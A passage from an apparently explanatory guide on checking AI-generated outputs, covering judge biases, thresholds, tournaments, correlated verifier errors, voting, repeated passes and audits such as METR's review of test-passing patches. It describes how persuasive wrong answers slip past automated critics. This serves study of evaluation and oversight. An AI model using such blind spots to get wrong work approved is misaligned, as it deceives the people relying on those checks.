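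Settings that look minor also changed the results. On a sample of the coding checks, telling the critic to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Asking about four or five requirements in one call, which saves money, made every tested model worse on coding, often by more than ten points. Accuracy measured with one requirement per call is therefore a poor estimate of accuracy with five.

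### Length, position and self-preference

Verdicts can also depend on things unrelated to correctness. One example is position bias, a tendency to prefer the first candidate, or the second, because of its position. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that this bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 language models it tested, but other recent measurements are less reassuring.

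| Source | Measurement of position bias |
|---|---|
| *Reliability without Validity* | Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured one position 50.2% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 62.5% |

*BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons in which a model's verdict changed with the order of the two summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such comparisons, and it chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first only once. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142 and showed a much weaker position bias. Long outputs seem harder to judge. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset when the order changed.

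Showing a comparator each pair in both orders and counting the contradictions tests it for order bias. Treating a contradiction as a tie removes the bias, but a comparator that contradicts itself on 55.6% of pairs gives a usable verdict on fewer than half.

Length bias is more persistent. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found it in all five of the language models from 2026 that it tested. It is harder to measure than position bias because a longer answer may really be better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) therefore compares judges with people. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, and Qwen2.5-7B favoured them 1.9 points less. A developer can also pad some labelled candidates with harmless repetition and see whether the verdicts change.

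Raw scores are a poor guide to self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 rated its own answers 0.86 points above those of other models, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points below. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) explains that a model tends to misjudge the same hard questions it answers wrongly, which can be mistaken for self-preference. The paper therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model.

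But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that self-preference remained in medical questions after a different control. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, so hiding the names isn't a reliable way to remove the bias. The size of the bias is still in dispute.

If one model is both generator and critic, the developer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because an f measured on that generator's wrong candidates already includes any self-preference. The cause matters more when a comparator chooses between its own outputs and another model's, since the bias could decide which model wins.

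### Setting a threshold for each generator

A critic's score threshold that suits one generator may not suit another. Suppose one generator's correct answers score 0.70 on average and its wrong ones 0.50, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. At a threshold of 0.65, the critic approves 69% of the correct answers and 7% of the wrong ones. A new generator writes more polished answers, which score 0.10 higher whether they are correct or wrong. At the same threshold, the critic now approves 93% of the correct answers and 31% of the wrong ones. If half of each generator's answers are correct, the share of approved answers that are correct falls from 91% to 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 restores the original rates.

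Iyengar found this pattern with 19 reward models on MATH-500. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than wrong answers from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would give. Pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to reset, so lowering their higher f for stronger generators requires better tests.

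The right threshold also depends on how many candidates the system draws. The filter at 0.5 cut the resolve rate of single attempts on SWE-bench Verified from 32.5% to 25.1%, so it must have rejected 23% of the correct patches. Iyengar's planning method, which picks the settings with the highest predicted success, used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. Stopping wrong patches doesn't raise the resolve rate, though, so a team that would be badly harmed by a wrong patch might still want to filter a single attempt.

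To choose a threshold, the developer calculates t and f at several thresholds on one part of the labelled sample. The developer should then recalculate both rates for the chosen threshold on another part, because the threshold that looks best on a sample often does so partly by chance.

### What a comparator's winner proves

A comparator shows only that one candidate seems better than another. If a system draws eight candidates and each has an independent 10% chance of being correct, all eight, including the winner, are wrong in 43% of cases (0.9^8). Mahdavi and colleagues used a real set of 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems, and for 15 of those problems none of the proofs was good enough to count as correct.

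A correct candidate can also lose in a knockout tournament, where the winner of each pair goes through to the next round. Eight candidates need three rounds, so if only one is correct and the comparator picks the better candidate 80% of the time, the correct one wins the tournament with probability 0.8^3, or about 51%.

An accuracy of 80% is realistic for difficult work. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash compared attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work through the command line. At best, it scored the successful attempt above a failed attempt at the same task 78.3% of the time.

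Part of the difficulty was ties, which occurred in 27% of comparisons when the model gave whole-number scores. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged over 20 score levels, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. This raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%, and combining three separate criteria raised it to 78.3%.

Their tournament starts by arranging the candidates in a random ring and comparing neighbours. Each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, so position bias cancels out on average. The tournament then compares each candidate with a few of the leaders instead of with every other candidate. With 20 candidates and three leaders, it takes 74 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 190.

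### When larger tournaments help

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, proved that a knockout tournament's chance of delivering a correct answer approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows. Let q be the probability that a candidate in one round is correct, and c the comparator's accuracy. In the next round, this probability becomes

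q + (2c − 1) × q(1 − q)

which is larger than q whenever c is above one half. With q = 10% at the start and c = 80%, the formula gives these results.

| Candidates | At least one is correct | The winner is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 57% | 34% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 76% |
| 256 | Almost 100% | 94% |

The proof assumes that the generator has some chance of solving the problem, and that candidates and comparisons are independent. It also assumes that the comparator does better than a coin flip on *every* pair of a correct and a wrong candidate, so an average accuracy of 80% isn't enough. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is restrictive.

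One kind of persuasive wrong answer is enough to make a tournament unreliable. Suppose one candidate in 100 contains an elegant but false argument, and the comparator picks it over candidates without one 80% of the time. By the same formula, such an answer wins 4% of tournaments with eight candidates, 15% with 64 and 62% with 1,024.

Chen and colleagues also analysed a league, which ranks candidates by their average win rate against several opponents. A correct candidate can then lose to one particular wrong answer and still finish first. The proof for leagues requires the generator to sometimes produce a correct solution with a higher average win rate than every wrong one. The elegant false argument would violate this condition too. Neither condition is always weaker than the other, and a developer can't confirm either one from the comparator's average accuracy.

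### An absolute check on the winner

The remedy is to check the winner with a verifier that can reject it, such as a critic with a threshold or a set of held-out tests, and to abstain if the winner fails. In the eight-candidate tournament, the winner is correct 34% of the time. If a critic with t = 90% and f = 15% then checks the winner, the system answers 40% of requests, and 75% of those answers are correct.

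That calculation uses an f measured on ordinary wrong candidates, but a wrong winner has already beaten several other candidates and may be unusually persuasive. If the critic accepts 40% of wrong winners, precision is only 54%. The developer therefore needs to run complete tournaments on labelled problems and measure the critic's t and f on the winners.

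## Check whether the checkers make the same mistakes

A second approval is useful only if the second verifier rejects wrong outputs that the first one accepted. If both verifiers accept the same wrong outputs, requiring both approvals catches no more errors than requiring one.

A verifier may share the generator's mistakes, two verifiers may share each other's, and a single verifier may repeat its own when the system calls it again. An f measured on the generator's own candidates already includes the mistakes the verifier shares with the generator. But a developer can't tell from each verifier's separate t and f whether two verifiers, or two calls to the same one, accept the same wrong candidates. To find out, the developer has to compare several verdicts on the same candidate.

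### What a second approval adds

Suppose 30% of candidates are correct (p = 0.3), and verifiers A and B each have t = 90% and f = 10%. Out of 1,000 candidates, A accepts 270 correct and 70 wrong ones, so precision is 79%. If B's mistakes are independent of A's, B accepts 243 of those 270 and seven of those 70, so precision after both approvals is 97%.

Now suppose their errors have a correlation of r = 0.4, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always make the same mistakes. The probability that both accept a wrong candidate is

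f² + r × f(1 − f) = 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6%

The same formula with t in place of f gives 84.6% for a correct candidate. About 254 correct and 32 wrong candidates now pass both verifiers, so precision is 89%. B accepts 46% of the wrong candidates that A accepted, but only 10% of wrong candidates overall.

| Correlation between A's and B's errors | Precision after both approvals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
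| 0.2 | 93% |
| 0.4 | 89% |
| 0.7 | 84% |
| 1 | 79% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 more than doubles the share of approved outputs that are wrong, from 2.8% to 7.3%.

Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested 27 independently written versions of one program on a million random inputs. Individual versions rarely failed, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than expected if their failures were independent.

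### When the verifier shares the generator's mistakes

Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
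|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But if the verifier makes the same mistake as the generator, for whatever reason, it will approve the wrong answer.

Suppose a judge answers each question itself and accepts a candidate that matches its own answer. Suppose also that the judge is wrong half the time on four-option questions that the generator got wrong. If the judge chose among the wrong options at random, it would match the generator's wrong answer in a third of those cases, and f would be 17%. If it matched at the 60% rate from Helm, f would be 30%.

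Kim and colleagues tested judges of this kind and found that each one overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. Each judge also underestimated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was incorrect.

Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for those similarities. A stronger critic should make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of its remaining mistakes may match those of a strong generator.

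When the same model generates and verifies an output, it may miss its own mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a study by Ken Tsui of 14 open models. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, but caught the same errors when the text came from someone else.

A model that agrees with itself more often isn't necessarily a safer choice for checking its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something with a given property and then to judge whether it had that property. Models whose two answers agreed more often also repeated more mistakes from a set that physicians had confirmed, though ten models are too few to explain why.

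### How many votes a panel is worth

Some systems have a panel of different models vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information such a panel provides. The nine judges came from seven model families and ranged from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Kohli mostly used language-inference tasks. In the main dataset, MNLI, a judge reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label.

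For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors over 1,000 items. The average was r = 0.391. A formula from survey sampling then gives the effective number of judges in a panel of k:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The average of the nine judges' errors therefore varies as much as the average for about two independent judges. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so no number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent ones, and the first five are already equivalent to 1.96.

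Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel's majority vote would be if each judge kept its error rates but made its mistakes independently. The table includes two other language-inference datasets and RewardBench, in which judges choose the better of two responses.

| Dataset | Effective judges | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
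| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel never did meaningfully better than its best member, and it did worse on three of the four datasets. You need labelled items to find the best member, but you also need them to check whether a panel is any good.

Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it seems. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges would have been right on about 99.98% of unanimous items. Agreement was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one judge disagreed.

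Weighting judges' votes by accuracy, or estimating each judge's error rates with a standard statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and one whose judges made errors independently. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the majority vote on MNLI more accurate.

These results may not carry over fully to judging code or proofs. People often disagree about language inference, and a judge that disagrees with the majority label on an ambiguous item may be reading it reasonably. But ambiguity doesn't seem to explain most of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent ones. The figure was even lower on RewardBench, whose answers don't depend on a vote. Newer judges could be more or less correlated than these.

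### When a majority vote lowers precision

A majority vote over several calls changes both t and f. Iyengar proves that the vote lowers the precision of approvals on a problem exactly when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong candidates by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

For example, suppose that 40% of wrong answers are persuasive and each fools any given call 70% of the time, while the rest never fool it. A single call then approves 28% of wrong answers (f). Suppose it also approves 90% of correct ones (t). With nine calls, a persuasive answer wins a majority 90% of the time, so f rises to 36%, while t rises only to almost 100%. If 30% of candidates are correct, precision falls from 58% to 54%, because voting amplifies the verdict that most calls give a candidate, even when that verdict is wrong.

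Iyengar tested this with answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and eight judge models, sending each call to a randomly chosen judge. The table shows the effect of replacing one call with a majority vote of nine calls.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Multiplied by 1.05 | Multiplied by 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | Multiplied by 1.03 | Multiplied by 1.07 |
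| Problems answered correctly | Between −0.3 and +0.1 points | Between +1.2 and +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using nine calls instead of one cost nine times as much there and brought no benefit. It lowered precision on 61% of the problems, though the average over all problems hardly changed.

On GPQA, nine calls raised precision on 86% of the problems. The largest gain, 4.8 points, came when the system chose among 64 candidates. Majority voting can therefore be worthwhile, but the same eight judges helped on only one of the two benchmarks, so a developer needs to test the vote on the kind of problem the system will handle.

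Calling the same judge repeatedly can correct only mistakes that vary from call to call. When Peng and colleagues tried this on a sample of their rubric checks, most of the gain came within three to five votes. On records of coding agents' work, five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's balanced accuracy by 4.3 points. For GPT-OSS-120B, three votes raised it by 0.6 points, but nine votes lowered it by 3.6.

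GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of these coding checks. On those checks, a single call was right 10.5% of the time, and a majority vote of five calls was right only 4.4% of the time. Peng and colleagues explain that voting reinforces the wrong verdict when most calls are wrong.

### Requiring several passes in a row

A stricter rule is to deliver an output only if every verifier call accepts it. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) applies this rule to proofs. The system writes a solution, asks a verifier for a list of errors, and revises the solution. It accepts a solution only after it passes verification five times. Huang and Yang report that the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models.

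Huang and Yang didn't measure the verifier's error rates. They report from experience that it seldom misses a critical error and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it did miss. If each call has an independent 10% chance of missing an error, five calls will all miss it once in 100,000 times. But if the verifier can't identify why a step is wrong, it may miss the error on every call.

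Han works out the mathematics of such chains. The wrong candidates that survive the early checks are the ones best at fooling the verifier, so each further check removes a smaller share of them. Suppose the verifier always accepts a share b of wrong candidates and never rejects a correct one. However many passes the system requires, precision can't exceed

p / (p + (1 − p)b)

With p = 0.3 and b = 5%, this ceiling is 90%.

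Real verifiers also reject some correct candidates, which makes long chains worse. The table uses the earlier verifier, with t = 90% and f = 10%, but now it always accepts half of the wrong candidates that pass a single call (b = 5%). Every other wrong candidate has the same small chance of passing each call, and each correct candidate has an independent 10% chance of being rejected on each call.

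| Passes required | Precision if errors are independent | Precision with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 97% | 87% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 84% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 75% |

With the blind spot, a second pass raises precision, but later passes lower it because they reject more correct candidates while the same wrong ones keep passing. Precision is lower after ten passes than after one. If the verifier always rejected the same 10% of correct candidates, precision would instead level off at about 89%. Huang and Yang's system limits the loss of correct solutions by reviewing the errors the verifier reports and letting the model clarify its proof.

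In a similar example from Han, precision peaks at 79% with five checks and falls to 62% with 20. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, so it explains how a long chain of checks can fail but not how often real chains do.

### Low overlap among strong judges

Peng and colleagues found that three strong judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, shared mistakes much less often. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. Peng and colleagues conclude that the mistakes depend more on the judge than on how hard the requirement is to check.

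That conclusion depends on what "overlap" means, which the paper doesn't define. Suppose two judges each give yes-or-no verdicts on the same 1,000 items. Each is wrong on 100 items, and both are wrong on 30 of them. Four reasonable measures of overlap then give very different impressions.

| Measure | Result | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Items both got wrong, as a share of items either got wrong | 18% | 5% |
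| Share of one judge's errors that the other repeats | 30% | 10% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.22 | 0 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 100% | 100% |

Kim and colleagues used the measure in the last row. It works for multiple-choice answers but is useless for accept-or-reject verdicts, because two wrong verdicts on the same candidate are always the same.

Peng and colleagues probably used the measure in the top row. If so, their judges' errors had a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, which is lower than Kohli's 0.39 but well above zero. Overlap also rises with the error rate, even when judges err independently. Two independent judges that were each wrong on 32% of items, as Kohli's typically were on MNLI, would have an overlap of 19%. The figures from Peng and colleagues are therefore encouraging, but they don't show that the judges' mistakes are independent.

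*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports very high overlap in errors, using another measure. The study covers Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch checked whether three inexpensive language-model judges gave the same wrong verdicts as each model on its most confident errors. The judges repeated 96.0% of Jev's errors and 86.5% of the Decider's, compared with about half if the errors had been independent.

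Other models are probably most likely to share a model's most confident errors, so these percentages would be too high for its errors in general. Some of the agreement may also come from the labels. Human raters may have followed conventions that nobody gave to the judges, which would make every judge appear wrong in the same direction.

The overlap still limited what a second judge could add. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated systems that keep a decision model's confident verdicts and pass the uncertain ones to a language-model judge. Even with the best thresholds chosen in hindsight, these systems beat the most accurate single judge by at most 2.7 points, and their main advantage was lower cost.

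### Measuring dependence from a labelled sample

The last section recommends labelling a sample of the generator's candidates. A developer can use the same sample to measure how much the verifiers' errors depend on one another. Every verifier should judge every candidate in the sample, including those that another verifier has rejected. If the system will call one verifier several times, the developer should call it at least that many times on each candidate.

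The simplest and most useful calculation is to apply the system's full acceptance rule, such as "both accept" or "at least five of nine accept", and count the correct and wrong candidates that pass. This gives t and f for the whole rule, which the developer can put into the usual precision formula without assuming that the checkers err independently.

Suppose verifiers A and B each accept 20 of 200 wrong candidates. If their errors were independent, about two would pass both, but nine do. The combined f is therefore 4.5% rather than 1%. With the base rate and combined t from the earlier example, precision is about 89%. Because nine is a small count, the 95% confidence interval for the combined f is wide, from about 2.4% to 8.3%, which puts precision between 81% and 94%.

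The correlation helps to explain the result and to compare pairs of verifiers. If x is the share of wrong candidates that both accept, then

r = (x − f_A × f_B) / √(f_A(1 − f_A) × f_B(1 − f_B))

In this case r = (0.045 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.39. The developer should calculate r separately for wrong and correct candidates. Mixing them would make two good verifiers look highly correlated just because both accept most correct candidates and reject most wrong ones.

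Two calls per wrong candidate are enough to estimate the correlation between repeated calls, but not to predict how often wrong candidates will pass a long series of calls. In one of Han's simulations, 10% of wrong candidates passed every call. In another, 10% passed each call with 97% probability. Five calls per candidate could barely distinguish the two cases, while 50 calls separated them clearly. A developer who plans to require ten passes should therefore measure how often wrong candidates pass all ten.

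Averaging over all problems can also mislead. On GPQA with 64 candidates, Iyengar used the judges' average error rates to predict that nine calls would give a gain of 10.0 points, but the actual gain was 4.8. A forecast that kept each problem's own candidates and acceptance rates together gave 4.6, because it preserved the link between a problem's difficulty and the judges' mistakes on it.

Mistakes in the reference standard look like correlated errors among the verifiers. If experts mislabel 5% of candidates, two perfect verifiers will both appear to be wrong on exactly those candidates. Before concluding that verifiers make the same mistakes, the developer should have an expert recheck the candidates that every verifier appeared to misjudge.

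### Choosing a second verifier

Small changes to a judge did little to make its mistakes more independent. In Kohli's tests, rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature (which makes a model's output more random) left the effective number of judges almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456.

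Using judges from different companies helped only slightly. On MNLI, the average correlation between judges from different families was 0.389, compared with about 0.44 within a family. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with only the best judge from each family was equivalent to 1.93 independent judges, fewer than the full panel was equivalent to.

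Adding a different generator can also help less than expected. Iyengar calculated that mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B on MATH would add five points if the two models failed independently. It added 1.6, because they mostly failed on the same problems.

Han recommends verifiers that use different evidence, such as tools or outside sources. This recommendation follows from the theory, but Han has not yet tested it on real verifiers. The reasoning is strongest when the new verifier receives information that the old one lacked. For example, running a program can reveal a crash that a critic missed when reading the code.

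A second verifier with a higher f may be the better choice if its errors are less correlated with the first verifier's. Suppose verifier A from the earlier example has accepted 270 correct and 70 wrong candidates. Verifier B, with f = 10% and a correlation of 0.4 with A, accepts 32 of the 70 wrong ones, which raises precision to 89%. Verifier C has the same t as B but f = 20%. If its errors are independent of A's, it accepts only 14 of the 70, which raises precision to 95%. The developer should therefore compare possible second verifiers on the wrong candidates that the first one accepts.

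## Audit a sample of approved outputs

In an audit, experts grade a random sample of approved outputs to estimate precision. The estimate doesn't require p, t or f, or the assumption that the verifiers err independently. But grading takes expert time, so the sample is often small, and the experts make mistakes too.

### The steps of an audit

The developer starts by freezing the generator, its prompts, the verifier, any score threshold and the limit on tries until the audit ends. If someone swaps the model halfway through, the result describes neither version. The developer also decides in advance how many outputs to grade, because a team that stops when the results look good will tend to stop after a lucky run.

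The sample comes from outputs that the system approved in normal use, on real user requests and with the usual number of tries. A random number generator picks the sample from the full list of these outputs. Outputs that users complained about are a poor substitute because they include only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

Graders shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote an output, how many tries it took, or what the verifier decided. If they know that the system approved every output in the sample, they know the verdict, which is one reason to mix in outputs it didn't approve.

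Each grader works from the written statement of what the user needs and notes which part an output fails to meet. For the patch that stops a crash on empty files, a grader with that statement would also try an upload from the mobile app, while one told only to "check the patch" might run the same tests that the system ran.

Some of the added outputs are controls, whose correctness is already known. They show how often the graders reject good work and pass bad work. A known-good control might be a human-written patch that has worked for years, and a known-bad control might be a past failure or, if those are scarce, a correct output with a planted error.

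The remaining additions are a random sample of outputs that the verifier rejected. They don't affect the precision estimate, but they show how many good outputs the verifier rejects.

### Samples and graders that give the wrong answer

Accuracy on raw candidates can differ widely from accuracy on approved outputs. In the first section's table, 20% of raw candidates were correct, against 60% of accepted ones. Grading raw candidates is easier because a developer can generate as many as needed, but even t and f measured on them can be misleading when the system delivers top scorers or tournament winners.

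The verifier is a poor grader for the sample because it has already accepted every output in it. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) describes a similar case from outside language models. The paper examines methods for generating artificial examples of a rare class of data. One method accepted an example only if it passed the standard check, so the same check later found no errors. An independent test found that up to 88% of the accepted examples belonged to the common class.

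A fresh call to the same model has a similar weakness. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for proving mathematical theorems. In early versions, one model wrote the proofs and separate calls to the same model checked them. The checker often missed subtle flaws, even though it couldn't see the prover's reasoning.

Labels that look like expert grades may also come partly from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories in the reference set, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model.

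### METR's review of patches that passed

In March 2026 the research organization METR published a study that follows most of these steps. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches addressed 95 issues from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025. METR's counts suggest that 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

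METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed patches on GitHub as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes. They knew people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. Patches for the same issue appeared in separate rounds, and METR found no sign that seeing an issue again made maintainers stricter or more lenient.

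The known-good controls were 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated these patches as 90% of the way to being ready to merge, so many rejections were probably over finishing touches that maintainers disagree about.

To adjust for this, METR divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate counts as 50%. The test score needed no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests. After adjustment, the share of AI patches that maintainers would merge was 24.2 percentage points below the share that passed the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. The raw gap was 34.9 points.

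Both gaps are measured over all attempts, including those that failed the tests, which METR assumed maintainers would reject. For a patch that passed, the relevant figure is the share of *passing* patches that maintainers would accept. METR's counts imply roughly the following:

| | Share of all attempts | Share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 56% | 100% |
| Maintainers would merge, unadjusted | 21% | 37% |
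| Maintainers would merge, adjusted | 31% | 55% |

The 37% is the better forecast of what a maintainer would do with the next passing patch. It varies by model, and the trade publication LeadDev reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of passing patches. The 55% compares the patches with human work that the projects had already accepted. That figure is imprecise because it relies on only 47 controls. The 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 53% to 81%, which would put the adjusted share between 46% and 71%.

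The main reason maintainers gave for each refusal was that the patch didn't fix the issue properly, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example because it ignored the project's conventions. Many refusals were about more than style, and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that a meaningful share concerned patches that failed to fix the underlying problem. The reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more basic faults in its passing patches. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

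Rejections over style matter to a maintainer but not to a user who only needs a working fix. If graders record their reasons, one audit can measure the verifier's precision separately for each claim, as the Aletheia study did for proofs.

METR also checked its assumption that maintainers would reject patches that failed the tests. It reviewed 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found one issue (3.7%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 19%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The patches came from a pilot and a later check, so they weren't a random sample. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that reject correct code, which is a reason to suspect that the true figure is higher.

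METR notes that its study covers only part of one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and that the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Maintainers didn't have the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognized human patches that their projects had merged. Most importantly, the agents couldn't revise a patch after review, as human contributors usually do. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write code that maintainers would merge, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

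To make up for the missing checks, METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader. This may have made the maintainers more trusting, in which case the true gap is larger. An audit can avoid this problem by instead giving graders the tools to run their own checks.

### How many outputs to grade

If experts grade 100 approved outputs and find 12 wrong, the estimated error rate is 12%, but another sample of 100 would probably give a different number. An exact binomial interval gives the range of error rates compatible with the result. Its lower limit is the rate at which 12 or more errors would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which 12 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Here the limits are about 6% and 20%, so precision could be between about 80% and 94%.

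The table gives the 95% exact interval when experts find 12% of the outputs wrong in samples of different sizes.

| Outputs graded | Wrong | Interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 3% to 31% |
| 100 | 12 | 6% to 20% |
| 400 | 48 | 9% to 16% |
| 1,600 | 192 | 10% to 14% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many outputs. A hundred outputs are enough to show that a system people believe is 99% accurate is far less accurate, but not to tell 85% accuracy from 90%.

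The calculation assumes that the graded outputs are independent, so it's best to spread them over many projects.

### QED's 17 accepted proofs

A small audit that finds no errors is easy to overrate. An and colleagues report that QED, a theorem-proving system, attempted 18 research projects proposed by mathematicians and solved five. QED's verifier first compares the claim the proof establishes with the original problem, word by word, and checks every citation. If the proof passes, the verifier examines it step by step.

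With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs. The mathematician responsible for each problem reviewed the accepted proofs and found all 17 correct. An and colleagues report this as an observed false-positive rate of 0 out of 17, but this rate is one minus precision, not f.

The formula for a run of passed tests gives a 95% upper limit of 16% on that error rate after 17 correct proofs. The two-sided exact interval, as in the table above, runs from 0 to 19.5%. If one approval in ten were wrong, a sample of 17 approved proofs would still have a 17% chance of containing no errors. An upper limit below 5% requires 59 correct outputs in a row.

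The 16% limit is optimistic because the proofs weren't independent. An and colleagues list 16 successful runs, including some with other models, and 12 of the 16 belong to a single project on fluid equations. If the accepted proofs were only as informative as four independent ones, the limit would be 53%. The experts also knew what they were reviewing. An and colleagues report no expert grades for the 197 rejected proofs, so t is unknown.

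The result is still encouraging for QED. In the Aletheia run on the Erdős problems, experts found 137 of 200 approved solutions fundamentally flawed. An error rate that high would almost never produce 17 correct proofs unless the proofs were very closely related.

Another QED proof shows why the written claim matters. In a run that used Claude Opus 4.6, the verifier accepted a solution to a problem about waves, but the experts found that it covered only a degenerate case. An and colleagues attribute this to the problem's wording, which set conditions too weak to exclude that case, rather than to QED. A grader would therefore pass the solution if asked whether it solved the problem as stated, but not if asked whether it gave the experts what they needed. QED later solved a corrected version of the problem.

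### Sampling by difficulty and attempt number

An average can hide large differences between groups. In METR's study, the adjusted gap was 18 points for the project scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. To get a figure for each group, a developer can divide approved outputs into strata and draw a random sample from each. Useful groupings include request type, difficulty and the attempt on which the verifier first accepted an answer.

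The table shows this for the earlier mixture of easy and hard problems, with ten tries allowed. Experts grade 100 approved outputs from each group, and the number correct happens to match the expected number.

| First approval on try | Share of all approvals | Correct, of 100 graded | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 87 | 79% to 93% |
| 2 to 5 | 45% | 71 | 61% to 80% |
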